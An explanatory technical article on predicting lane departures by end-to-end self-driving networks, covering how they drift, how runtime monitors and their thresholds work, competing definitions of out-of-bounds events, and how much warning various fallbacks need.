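# Predicting when an end-to-end self-driving network will leave its lane

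## How a steering network drives and how it drifts off the road

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that maps sensor input directly to a steering command or a planned path. In the simplest case, it takes an image from one front camera and outputs a single number for the steering. Self-driving cars have traditionally used a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control instead. Engineers can check each module separately, and if the lane detector finds no lane, the rest of the system can use that information. A small steering network has no lane detector and returns a steering command for every image, even one very unlike its training data. If the command is slightly wrong, the car starts to leave its lane while every component appears to work normally.

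A runtime monitor is meant to warn of an impending failure, usually an out-of-bounds event, in which the car leaves the lane or road area it has to stay in. The monitor scores the driving situation while the car is moving and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A fallback then takes over, which may be a human driver, a second controller or a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state. How early a monitor could warn depends on how the network learned to steer and how fast its mistakes grow.

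### Learning to steer from recordings

Steering networks of this type learn to imitate human drivers. While a person drives, a camera films the road and a computer records the driver's steering command for each image. During training, the network computes a command from an image, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring that command closer to the driver's. Researchers call this behavioural cloning. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes the same pairing of images and commands in two early systems: ALVINN, a tiny network from 1989 with 30 hidden units, and DAVE, which used two cameras and a convolutional network (one that scans the image with small learned filters).

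NVIDIA's DAVE-2 brought the method to ordinary roads, and much of the later research on lane departures uses this network or a close copy. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. The first layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers extract features, and three fully connected layers turn the features into a steering command. The command is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A network cannot output the infinite turning radius of a car going straight, but 1/r is zero in that case and changes smoothly from negative for left turns to positive for right turns. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the network's 1/r and the target.

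By March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving data. To train lane following, they kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled them at ten images per second, and included a higher share of curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. The network learned to detect road outlines from the steering signal alone, without labelled lanes or road edges. Bojarski and colleagues note that the layers that recognise the road cannot be clearly separated from the layers that steer, so an engineer has no internal lane estimate to check.

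DAVE-2 drove well for its time. On a typical trip in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. In simulator tests, the team assumed that each human intervention takes six seconds. If that also held on the road, 98% would mean roughly one takeover every five minutes.

### Why a small steering error grows

A careful driver stays near the centre of the lane, so recordings of good human driving contain few images taken from a car half a metre off centre and pointing at the verge, and few examples of how to steer back. Bojarski and colleagues state that a network trained only on such data will slowly drift off the road.

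The drift appears only in closed loop, that is, when the network's outputs move the vehicle and so determine which image comes next. Suppose a car travels at 30 mph on a straight road, and its network receives ten images per second. At the first image the car is centred and the right answer is 0, but the network returns 0.002, the command for a very gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres. One image later the car has moved forward by 1.3 metres and sideways by less than two millimetres. Suppose also that the error grows as the view becomes less familiar, by a further 0.002 for every half metre off centre. These error figures are invented, and the rest follows from geometry:

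| Image | Time | Distance off centre | Heading error | Steering error (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0 m | 0° | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.05 m | 0.8° | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 1.0 s | 0.19 m | 1.7° | 0.0028 |
| 15 | 1.5 s | 0.46 m | 3.0° | 0.0038 |
| 20 | 2.0 s | 0.91 m | 4.8° | 0.0056 |

At image 21 the car is more than a metre off centre, the distance at which NVIDIA's simulator counted an intervention. If the error had stayed at 0.002, the car would have got there only three images later. Most of the drift in this example comes from geometry, since a constant steering error turns the car a little further with every metre and the sideways distance grows with the square of the distance driven. The unfamiliar images make the car drift faster. An open-loop test, where the network only receives images recorded earlier, would not show this drift, because each new image shows the road from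 where the human driver had the car, and the network's error stays at 0.002.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the general problem. Suppose a learned driver makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured on the situations that the expert encounters. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number in T steps would be about Tε. In closed loop the bound is T²ε, because one early mistake can lead to situations absent from the training data, where the learner may keep making mistakes until the end. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.1 to as many as 10. This is the worst case, and growth is closer to linear when the driver can recover within a few steps.

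In the same paper, Ross and colleagues ran a small experiment similar to lane keeping. They trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game, where the track floats in space and the kart falls if it goes over the edge. Training on more laps driven by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the extra laps were much alike and included no recoveries. They then let the learned controller drive, recorded the situations it got into, had the expert supply the correct steering for those situations, and retrained the controller on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off.

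DAVE-2's designers used a remedy that took less work. Two extra cameras, to the left and right of the main one, recorded the road from off centre, and software shifted and rotated images to cover the positions in between. For each altered image, the designers changed the target command to one that would bring the car back within two seconds. A network trained this way can correct the error in the example above. As the car moves right, the steering command shifts left, and the car settles slightly to one side of centre. However, the recovery images come from the same recorded drives as the other training images, so they show unusual positions on the road only in the light and weather of those drives. In other conditions, the correcting command may be as wrong as the one that caused the drift.

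### Planners that output a path

The leading designs now output a trajectory, a series of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds, instead of steering directly. A separate controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this shift. UniAD combines detection, tracking, mapping, motion prediction and planning in one network. VAD does similar work but represents lanes and road users as vectors, which take less computation than a dense grid. DriveTransformer keeps parallel sets of internal variables for road users, the map and the plan. Vision-language-action models build on a large language model that also takes in images. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), EMMA writes its output as text, while ORION passes a special token from the language model to a planner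 that generates the path.

These systems are also far bigger. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, and the company compresses it to about 2 billion for use in a car, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's report on an industry summit, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026). In the car, a conventional driving stack computes its own trajectory, and an arbitration layer chooses between that trajectory and the model's in real time.

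The newer designs also let monitoring software compare a planned path with the drivable area before the car follows it, and read the internal variables for traffic and road layout. But drift is still a problem. Guan and colleagues conclude that plain behavioural cloning remains fragile once the car leaves the situations the expert drove through.

Most of the evidence on predicting lane departures still comes from networks of the DAVE-2 type. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested DAVE-2 and two other steering networks of its generation. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, used DAVE-2 again in the same simulator to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. Work on the large planners has mostly tried to predict other events. Liang,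 Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used the internal variables of UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer to predict collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and deviations from the route, but a car can drift across a lane line without any of these happening.

### The parts of a monitor

Stocco and Calzana built SelfOracle, a monitor whose structure many later monitors share. It receives the same camera images as the steering network and computes a score for each one. SelfOracle's score rises as the image looks less like the training data.

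Single scores are noisy, so SelfOracle averages the scores of the last few images. If the score is normally 1, one odd image with a score of 5 raises a ten-image average only to 1.4, which triggers no alarm. Averaging also slows the response to a lasting change. If the score jumps to 5 and stays there, the average takes five images to reach 3. At ten images per second, that is half a second of the roughly two seconds the car in the example took to drift a metre.

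The monitor then compares the smoothed score with a threshold. Stocco and Calzana set theirs using drives in nominal conditions, which resemble the training data, so that only a small, fixed share of normal images would exceed it. A score above the threshold raises an alarm, which should start the fallback. In their experiments, they ran the monitor on recorded drives, so the alarms never started a fallback.

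Monitors differ most in what they take as input. Black-box monitors use only the input to the steering network. They work with any network without changing it and can respond to fog or darkness that the training data lacked, although Grewal and colleagues note that most of them need the network's training images. They can miss faults in the network itself. For example, a poorly trained network may leave the road at a certain bend in perfect sunshine, when the image looks normal. White-box monitors have some chance of detecting such a fault because they use information from inside the network, such as how much its output varies when parts of it are switched off at random. They require access to the network and often more computing time.

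If the network plans a path, a monitor can also use that path as an input. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) mentions monitors that check the path against the predicted movements of nearby road users and hand control to a fallback controller. Access to the network's internals is not always an advantage. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) predicted large planning errors in VAD more accurately from its observable inputs and outputs than from its internal state.

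### The simulators behind the evidence

Nearly all the experiments take place in simulation, because researchers can't let real cars run off the road hundreds of times. Most of the lane-specific results come from a simulator that the online school Udacity built for students learning to clone driving behaviour. Udacity released the source code in February 2017, as reported in Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017). A user first steers a car around a track to collect images and steering angles, and then lets a trained network drive.

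Stocco and Calzana added a third track to the two supplied, making a lake, a jungle and a mountain course, and kept the default speed cap of 30 mph. At that speed and 10 to 13 images per second, the car travels a little over a metre between images. They also wrote an extension that adds darkness, rain, snow and fog, whose intensity rises and falls over 60 seconds, and a detector that registers when the car hits an object or leaves the road and then returns it to the road. In a total of 72 simulations, each of the three steering networks drove two laps of each track under eight conditions: the training conditions, four single changes (a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog), and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather.

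The networks were trained until they could drive several laps in normal conditions without leaving the road, so the vast majority of departures come from runs with injected darkness or weather. Because strange images and failures occur together, any test on these data favours monitors that look for strange images. Grewal and colleagues partly correct for this by including runs in which the network itself was faulty. These faults were introduced through mutation testing, in which software is deliberately damaged to check whether its tests detect the damage.

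Research on the larger planners mostly uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving with adjustable sensors and weather (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, *CARLA*, 2017). It includes traffic and pedestrians, and it can log lane errors directly. For example, *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) records drifting onto the opposite lane or the sidewalk as infractions. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard closed-loop test built on CARLA, with 220 short routes of about 150 metres that cover 44 kinds of traffic situation in 23 weather conditions and 12 towns.

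Even in a closed-loop test, a network's steering errors may not affect where the car goes. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller often discards the steering implied by the planned path and aims at the next point on the route instead, in some scenarios for more than half of all images. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). A dummy that ignored its sensors and steered towards the route points at constant speed scored 48.57. For UniAD at least, drives recorded under the default controller probably contain far fewer lane departures than the network would produce by following its own path.

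## What counts as an out-of-bounds event

Anyone who tests a monitor must first decide what counts as leaving the lane, because that definition determines whether an alarm was correct. According to *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), out-of-bounds incidents are among the most common failure criteria in simulation testing, and they include departures from the lane or from the roadway. These boundaries are different, since a car that crosses the centre line has left its lane but is still on the road.

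### Judging the car instead of the steering angle

Stocco and Calzana explain why a steering failure can't be defined as a large difference between the network's steering angle and the correct one. Comparing outputs with correct answers works for an image classifier because a person can tell what the image shows, but on a new stretch of road nobody knows the best angle. Even if they did, it would be hard to say how large a difference makes an angle wrong. Two good drivers can take the same bend at different angles, one close to the inside and the other wider, and both stay in lane.

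Their definition of misbehaviour therefore refers to the whole vehicle. A network misbehaves in a test scenario if its outputs cause the vehicle to violate its requirements. If a burst tyre drags the car onto the verge, the car is out of bounds but the network has not misbehaved. The requirements can concern comfort as well as safety, so a network that makes the car weave around the centre of its lane may also be misbehaving. Stocco and Calzana limit their experiments to collisions and out-of-bounds events.

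An engineer can still derive a steering limit from a rule about the car, but has to assume how long the error lasts. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for small steering networks in CARLA. If the steering is off by a constant angle Δδ (in radians) for T seconds, the car moves sideways by about

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

where v is the speed and L the wheelbase. Their car drove at 20 mph and had 0.668 m of room on each side. By this formula, an error of 2° takes it out of its lane in about 1.2 seconds. The same error in a single image moves the car less than 2 cm before the next command arrives a fifth of a second later, and that command may correct it. Ghalan and colleagues set their limit at 0.84°, which corresponds to an error lasting about 1.85 seconds. They fitted this duration on one road and reused it on another.

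### Rules based on the lane

Many rules use the distance between the middle of the car and the middle of the lane, known as the cross-track error. In CARLA, a row of waypoints can mark the path to follow. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) computes the error from these waypoints as ‖w‖ sin θ, where w is the vector from one waypoint to the car and θ is the angle between w and the line from that waypoint to the next.

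Researchers set very different limits on this distance. Ghalan and colleagues use half the difference between the lane width and the car width. For a 3.5 m lane and a car 2.164 m wide, mirrors included, this gives the 0.668 m above, at which the side of the car reaches the edge of the lane. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) sets the limit at half the lane width, whatever the width of the car. In the same lane that would be 1.75 m, with half the car already outside. NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded traffic scenes, has a lane-keeping rule that sets the limit at 0.5 m. According to *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the car breaks this rule only if it stays beyond the limit for two seconds, and intersections do not count.

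Other rules use the share of the car's area outside the lane. They are common in competitions for software that generates difficult roads, where the aim is to make a driving program leave the right-hand lane of a two-lane road. In the competition reported in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023), a DAVE-2 network failed when more than 10% of the car was outside the lane. The other driver, BeamNG.AI, which comes with the simulator and knows the whole road in advance, failed only when more than 85% was outside. The winning road generator caused an average of 43.3 failures per run for BeamNG.AI and 6.0 for DAVE-2. These counts do not show which drives better, because the thresholds differed and BeamNG.AI had a much higher speed limit (70 km/h against 25).

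Test generators may guide their search with a different measure from the one that decides failure. In *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022), the search minimises half the lane width minus the car's distance from the lane centre, which reaches zero when half the car is outside the lane. The car fails well before that point if the limit is 10% of the car outside the lane, and only after it if the limit is 85%.

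United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) uses the front tyres to define a lane crossing. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which control steering and speed at up to 130 km/h on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Such a system must keep the vehicle in its lane and ensure that it "does not unintentionally cross any lane marking", measured from the "outer edge of the front tyre to outer edge of the lane marking". If the outer edge of the marking is the one farther from the car, a tyre may run on the paint without breaking the rule. When another car cuts in, timing of the intrusion starts later, once that car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the marking. In June 2026 a UN forum also approved rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

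A difference of 10 or 20 cm between two rules can matter, because normal driving leaves little room between the car and the lane boundary. *Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* (2021) measures the distance from each corner of the car to the boundary and uses the smallest, which is negative when a corner is outside the lane. The smallest distance was between 20 and 40 cm in 14 of 15 automated merging manoeuvres at a test junction, and 10 cm in the other. The paper describes 20 to 40 cm as typical even on straight roads.

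### Rules based on the road or the route

Stocco and Calzana added a detector to the Udacity simulator that represents the car's body as a mesh and uses the game engine to identify what the mesh touches. A car touching the road is on track, while contact with anything else counts as a crash or an out-of-bounds event, depending on what the car touched. The detector ignores lane markings, so drifting over a painted line onto more road does not count as a failure.

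Software can apply a similar rule to a planned path by placing the car's outline, called its footprint, at each point and checking whether it touches the edge of the road on a map. Advani checked VAD's plans this way, using maps from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. The maps divide the road into lanes and road segments, but the check used only the outer boundary of these areas combined, so it did not flag a plan for entering the next lane.

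Such rules can miss dangerous errors. NAVSIM's original score penalises leaving the drivable area but gives no weight to driving on the wrong side. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that were almost identical in everything the score measures, but one path in each pair ran against traffic. The wrong-way paths ran against traffic for an average of 8.8 m, yet the mean difference in score was only 0.00002. Training a planner to raise this score can also make its lane keeping worse. When developers trained the smaller version of the ReCogDrive planner with the score as the reward, its score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its result on the separate lane-keeping rule fell from 0.860 to 0.802.

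One way to avoid this is to record the two kinds of departure separately. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) measures the distance to the nearest oncoming lane and the distance to the nearest non-road area.

The large planners tested in CARLA often have to meet the looser requirement of following the assigned route. Liang and colleagues count a route deviation as a rule violation that can end a test run. A car can drift over a lane line without deviating from its route, or deviate by missing a turn while staying in its lane.

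### The same drift under eight rules

Suppose a lane is 3.5 m wide between its markings. Each marking is 10 cm wide, and 50 cm of paving separates the right-hand one from the grass. A car 1.8 m wide, with tyres flush with its sides, starts in the centre and drifts right at 0.5 m/s while staying almost parallel to the lane. After one second, the monitor raises an alarm. The UN regulation on lane departure warning systems, published on EUR-Lex, calls the sideways speed at the moment of warning the "rate of departure".

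| The event begins when | Distance off centre | Time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| the side of the car reaches the lane edge | 0.85 m | 1.7 s | 0.7 s |
| the front tyre passes the outer edge of the marking | 0.95 m | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |
| the car is 1 m off centre | 1.00 m | 2.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 10% of the car is outside the lane | 1.03 m | 2.1 s | 1.1 s |
| the car touches the grass | 1.45 m | 2.9 s | 1.9 s |
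| the car has been over 0.5 m off centre for two seconds | 1.50 m | 3.0 s | 2.0 s |
| the middle of the car reaches the lane edge | 1.75 m | 3.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 85% of the car is outside the lane | 2.38 m | 4.8 s | 3.8 s |

Every row has the same monitor, car and alarm, yet the longest lead time is more than five times the shortest. If the fallback needs 1.5 seconds, the alarm comes too late under the first four rules and in time under the others. A map-based check of the car's actual footprint would give a lead time of 2.9 seconds if the map marks the road's edge at the grass, but 1.7 seconds if it marks it at the lane edge.

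The choice of rule also affects false alarms. Suppose the car turns back after 2.5 seconds and returns to the centre at the same sideways speed. It gets no farther than 1.25 m off centre, so it never touches the grass, and neither of the last two rules registers an event. The alarm was therefore false under those three rules but correct under the other five, including the two-second rule.

The rules differ most in when they register an event if the car drifts slowly. The first and last rules in the table trigger 1.53 m apart, a distance that takes about three seconds to cover at 0.5 m/s. In the previous section's example, the car drove at 30 mph and pointed 4.8° to the side after two seconds, so it was moving sideways at about 1.1 m/s and would cover the same distance in less than a second and a half. A lead time therefore means little unless the rule is also given, because two studies with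 different rules can report different lead times for equally good monitors.

### Planned paths that miss the recorded one

The definition of failure can also change how often failures occur and how hard they are to predict. Advani's audit of VAD shows this with several definitions, called endpoints. For each recorded frame, VAD planned six points over the next three seconds, and the audit compared this path with the one the human driver took.

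For the boundary endpoint, a frame counted as a failure if the planned footprint touched the edge of the road when the human driver's footprint did not, which happened in 15.26% of frames. For the cross-track endpoint, a frame counted as a failure if the planned position after three seconds was more than 1 m to the side of the human driver's path. This happened in 31.5% of eligible frames, which excluded those where the car was nearly stationary. The audit measured sideways error separately because the total distance between the planned and human positions also includes differences in speed. In 79.2% of eligible frames, the planned position after three seconds was more than 1 m ahead of or behind the human driver's, which may only mean that VAD planned to drive faster or slower.

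Some endpoints were also easier to predict than others. The audit measured this with AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen safe frame. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One type of monitor, trained separately for each endpoint on the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path, reached 0.909 for cross-track error and 0.818 for boundary contact.

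Part of such a result can come from recognising difficult roads. Cross-track failures occurred in 24.7% of frames on nearly straight paths and 52.5% on strongly curved ones, and on the curved paths the best AUROC fell to about 0.70. The effect was stronger for another outcome, a difference of more than 10° between the planned and human headings at the end of the path. A monitor that received only the driving command reached an AUROC of 0.795 on this outcome, because such differences were common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths alone, every monitor was close to chance at predicting these heading differences.

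A human drove the car in every recording and VAD's plans had no effect on it, so none of these failures is an actual departure. A plan can end more than 1 m from the human's path and still be in the lane, for example if the human drove near one edge. Boundary contact is closer to an out-of-bounds event, but a car following the plan might have received a better plan before it reached the edge. The 15.26% figure is therefore not a rate of leaving the road. The real rate could be lower for these reasons, or higher because small errors cannot build up in an open-loop test.

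### Crossing a line on purpose

A rule based only on geometry counts every lane change as a failure. UN Regulation No. 157 avoids this with the word "unintentionally" and a list of permitted crossings. A car with sufficient sensors to the front, side and rear may cross a marking to change lanes, to avoid a collision in an emergency, to make way for emergency vehicles, or to drive around an obstacle that partly blocks its lane. After making way or passing an obstacle, it must return to its lane or aim to do so.

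Of these crossings, lane changes are easy to identify in a recording because, under the regulation, a lane change procedure starts when the car turns on its indicators and ends when it turns them off. The car's duty to keep to its lane is suspended in between, so an evaluator can leave out that period. An evasive swerve is harder to identify because its path may look just like a sudden steering error. The regulation permits one only as part of an emergency manoeuvre, when a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent it. To apply that test, the evaluator needs to know where the other road users were and how they were moving.

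Counting intended lane crossings as failures distorts a monitor's results. If the monitor correctly raises no alarm during a safe overtaking manoeuvre, it is scored as having missed a failure. A monitor trained on such labels may also learn to raise an alarm at every lane change, and it would then score well on a test set with the same labelling mistake.

The small steering networks largely avoid this difficulty because they only have to follow the road. Planners that drive in traffic need a rule that allows intended crossings, and the existing rules all have gaps. Zhu and colleagues note that NAVSIM's lane-keeping rule skips intersections, so it misses any car that drifts there. Advani's comparison with the human driver accepts any lane change that the human also made, but it can penalise a safe one that the human did not make. A third option is to accept every crossing that the planner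 intended. But a planner that misreads the road may plan a path across the line and follow it exactly, so the evidence that a crossing was justified must come from another source, such as the assigned route or the recorded positions of other vehicles.

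## How much warning a fallback needs

An alarm one second before a lane departure may be early enough for a backup controller but far too late for a driver who is reading a message. How early a monitor must warn depends on how long the fallback takes and how fast the car is moving towards the edge of its lane.

### The time budget

Several things have to happen between the first visible sign of trouble and the car's return to a safe path. Their durations add up to the time budget:

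T = t_image + t_compute + t_smooth + t_switch + t_recover

Here t_image is the wait for a camera image that shows the problem, t_compute is the time to score that image, and t_smooth is the delay from averaging several scores. t_switch is the time to choose a fallback and hand over control, and t_recover is the time the fallback needs to get the car onto a safe path.

At ten images per second, the wait for an image is at most 0.1 s. Scoring it is usually quick. On a desktop processor, Grewal and colleagues measured 12.8 ms per image for SelfOracle and 2.5 ms for a group of five steering networks whose disagreement serves as the score. The slowest monitor they timed was ThirdEye (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, *ThirdEye*, 2022). It derives its score from attention maps, which show the parts of the image that influence the steering. Computing these maps took 105 times as long as the group of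 networks, or about a quarter of a second if the comparison is with the group of five.

Smoothing the score often delays a warning more than computing it does. *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) averaged the scores over one second of driving. If the score has to stay high for half a second before the average crosses the threshold, that delay is about 40 times as long as SelfOracle takes to compute a score.

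Lead time starts at the alarm, after the smoothing delay, and has to cover the handover and the recovery. It may also have to cover computing time, because in a test on recorded drives an alarm can carry the timestamp of the image that caused it. A real monitor would raise the alarm slightly later, after processing the image.

### Time to lane crossing

The time available is easiest to estimate for a car that drifts in a straight line. Its time to lane crossing is the sideways distance to the boundary, d, divided by its sideways speed:

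TLC = d / (v sin θ)

where v is the car's speed and θ the angle between its heading and the lane. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) with a heading error of 3°, the car moves sideways at 0.7 m/s. If it has 0.9 m to the boundary, it crosses in 1.3 seconds.

A fallback has to start before then, because the car keeps drifting while the fallback straightens it. If the fallback can accelerate the car sideways at 2 m/s², it needs 0.35 s to cancel a drift of 0.7 m/s, and the car moves another 12 cm in that time. The last column of this table allows for that distance:

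| Speed | Heading error | Sideways speed | Time to crossing | Latest start for corrective steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 3° | 0.70 m/s | 1.3 s | 1.1 s |
| 70 mph | 1° | 0.55 m/s | 1.6 s | 1.5 s |
| 70 mph | 3° | 1.64 m/s | 0.55 s | 0.14 s |

At motorway speed, a heading error of 3° leaves time for one or two camera images before the correction must begin. A monitor that averages its scores over a second would have to detect the problem before the error reached 3°.

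The formula gives too much time when the car is still turning. In the first section's example, the car was 0.19 m off centre after one second, with a heading error of 1.7°. The formula predicts that it will be 1 m off centre two seconds later, but it actually got there in 1.1 seconds because its heading error kept growing. A better estimate includes the steering error κ, measured as 1/r, and solves

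d = (v sin θ) t + ½ v² κ t²

for t. This gives about 1.2 seconds. The same equation shows how little time there is if a network misses a bend. A car that drives straight on at 30 mph where the road begins to curve with a radius of 50 m covers 0.9 m sideways in 0.7 seconds, even though its heading was perfect when the bend began.

### Handing over to the driver

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews how quickly people take over from an automated car. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2°. In a meta-analysis it cites of 520 takeover cases, the average was 2.72 s, and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. Drivers were faster in 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, averaging 1.14 s and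 ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 s across manufacturers.

Even a takeover time of 1.14 s would use up nearly all the time in the 30 mph example, and takeover time ends when the driver starts to steer, before the car has changed direction. According to the review, takeover times are also right-skewed, so some drivers take far longer than the mean. A safe design has to give them enough time too.

Getting the driver to take over faster may not keep the car in its lane. Sekadakis and Yannis, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, examined 51 studies and associated alerts with a 64.7% reduction in takeover time and head-up displays with a 14.8% reduction. However, a summary of their work by NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens, reports that shorter takeover times were associated with stronger acceleration and greater lane variability. Urgent situations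 may partly explain this, since they call for fast and forceful reactions.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, allows much more time. According to the introduction reproduced by MarkLines, the system must be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. Any on-board display the driver is using for other activities must switch off when the request begins. The minimum time usually quoted is ten seconds for the driver to respond before the system starts to stop the car. A car drifting at 0.7 m/s would move 7 m sideways in that time, so the handover works only if something keeps steering correctly during the wait.

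Under the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems (published on EUR-Lex), the system does not completely take over the driving task, and the driver remains responsible throughout. A driver who is already watching the road does not need time to look up and understand the scene, but still has to notice that the steering is wrong.

A human takeover therefore suits problems that build up over many seconds, such as fog thickening or the car nearing the limits of its operational design domain. Once the car has begun to drift, a person will usually be too slow unless they were already watching the road with their hands on the wheel.

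### Backup steering, slowing down and stopping

A backup controller can start correcting within a fraction of a second. It might detect the lane markings and steer towards the middle of the lane, which is much simpler than driving in traffic. In the 30 mph example, it has 1.1 seconds to begin. If the new image, the score and the smoothing take 0.6 seconds, half a second remains for the handover and for the steering motor to respond. That is enough only if the backup controller is already running and knows where the lane is when the alarm comes. Starting up and finding the markings first would use most of that half second.

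Slowing down helps most before a drift begins. With the same heading or steering error, a car follows the same path at any speed, so at half the speed it takes twice as long to reach the lane boundary, and the camera records twice as many images. A monitor that responds to fog or darkness could lower the speed first and trigger a stronger fallback only if its score stayed high.

Braking alone does little once the car is drifting. In the 30 mph example, the car reaches the boundary after 17.2 m, and braking at 3 m/s² delays the crossing only from 1.3 to about 1.6 seconds. The car takes 4.5 seconds and 30 m to stop, and if nothing corrects its heading, it ends up almost 0.7 m beyond the boundary. To stop before the boundary, it would have to brake at more than 5.2 m/s². A stop therefore needs something to steer the car while it brakes, and the network that caused the alarm may be unable to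 steer it correctly.

At higher speeds, the car needs working steering for even longer. Braking at 3 m/s² from 130 km/h, the limit under UN Regulation No. 157, takes 12 seconds and about 217 m to stop the car. The 2022 amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) added rules for minimal risk manoeuvres, which bring a car to a safe state without the driver's help.

Stopping in the lane is the simplest fallback because the car only has to follow the road, but it leaves the car stationary in front of other traffic. Stopping on the shoulder avoids this, but the car must find a free stretch of shoulder, check for other vehicles and cross a lane marking on purpose. This takes longer and requires a system that understands more of the scene than a simple lane keeper does.

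### Where the three-second figure comes from

Studies in the Udacity simulator often treat three seconds as enough warning at 30 mph. Grewal and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Stocco and Tonella as indicating that three seconds is "sufficient to avoid failures" at this speed. But Stocco and Tonella make a weaker claim, based on their own experience with the simulator, that three seconds is "sufficient to anticipate most misbehaviors". An alarm raised before a failure doesn't guarantee that the car stays on the road.

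In Stocco and Tonella's experiment, DAVE-2 drove in rain that grew heavier until the car crashed or left the track. They then checked whether the monitor's average score exceeded its threshold in the last one to five seconds before each failure. The monitor performed similarly from one to three seconds before the failure and worse beyond four. Its alarms did not slow the car or change its steering, so the experiment could not measure how long a recovery takes. Stocco and Tonella list reduced speed, braking and parking in a safe place as possible reactions, but leave the choice between them to later work.

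Whether three seconds is enough depends on the fallback. At 30 mph, a backup lane keeper would have more than enough time. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 s would just be starting to steer. A car braking from 30 mph at 3 m/s² would travel nearly 27 m in those three seconds and still be moving at 4.4 m/s, or about 10 mph.

### Pairing the network with a checked controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a large driving network, whose behaviour nobody can yet fully verify, with a simple controller that engineers can analyse thoroughly. The network drives most of the time, and a switch transfers control to the simple controller before the car reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

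For lane keeping, the switching rule follows from the calculations above. If w is the sideways speed, a the sideways acceleration available and t_delay the time until the backup steering takes effect, the car can still recover as long as

d > w t_delay + w² / 2a

With a delay of 0.3 s and the 30 mph figures, the switch must act while the car is at least 33 cm from the boundary. With a 3° heading error at 70 mph, the required distance is 1.16 m, but the car in the example has only 0.9 m. The switch would then have to react while the heading error was still small, or respond to a sign that the network was about to steer badly. Catching such signs is the main reason to add a learned monitor to a rule based on the car's position.

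In a related design, called doer/checker, the network proposes an action and a separate checker tests it before the car carries it out. It suits planners that output a path, which the checker can examine as a whole. With a small steering network, the checker has to predict where the current command would take the car and how long the network will keep steering that way.

Both designs depend on independent information about the road. If the checker finds the lane in the same foggy image that misled the network, it may approve a bad command or reject a good one. Redundant computers do not solve this, since they protect only against hardware faults.

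Companies have begun to combine learned and conventional driving software in a similar way. NVIDIA's arbitration layer, for example, chooses between a conventional trajectory and the learned model's. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes an architecture with diverse and redundant hardware, sensors and software. The company is also exploring whether models that predict how a scene will develop can distinguish anomalies that require fail-safe behaviour from those the car can ignore.

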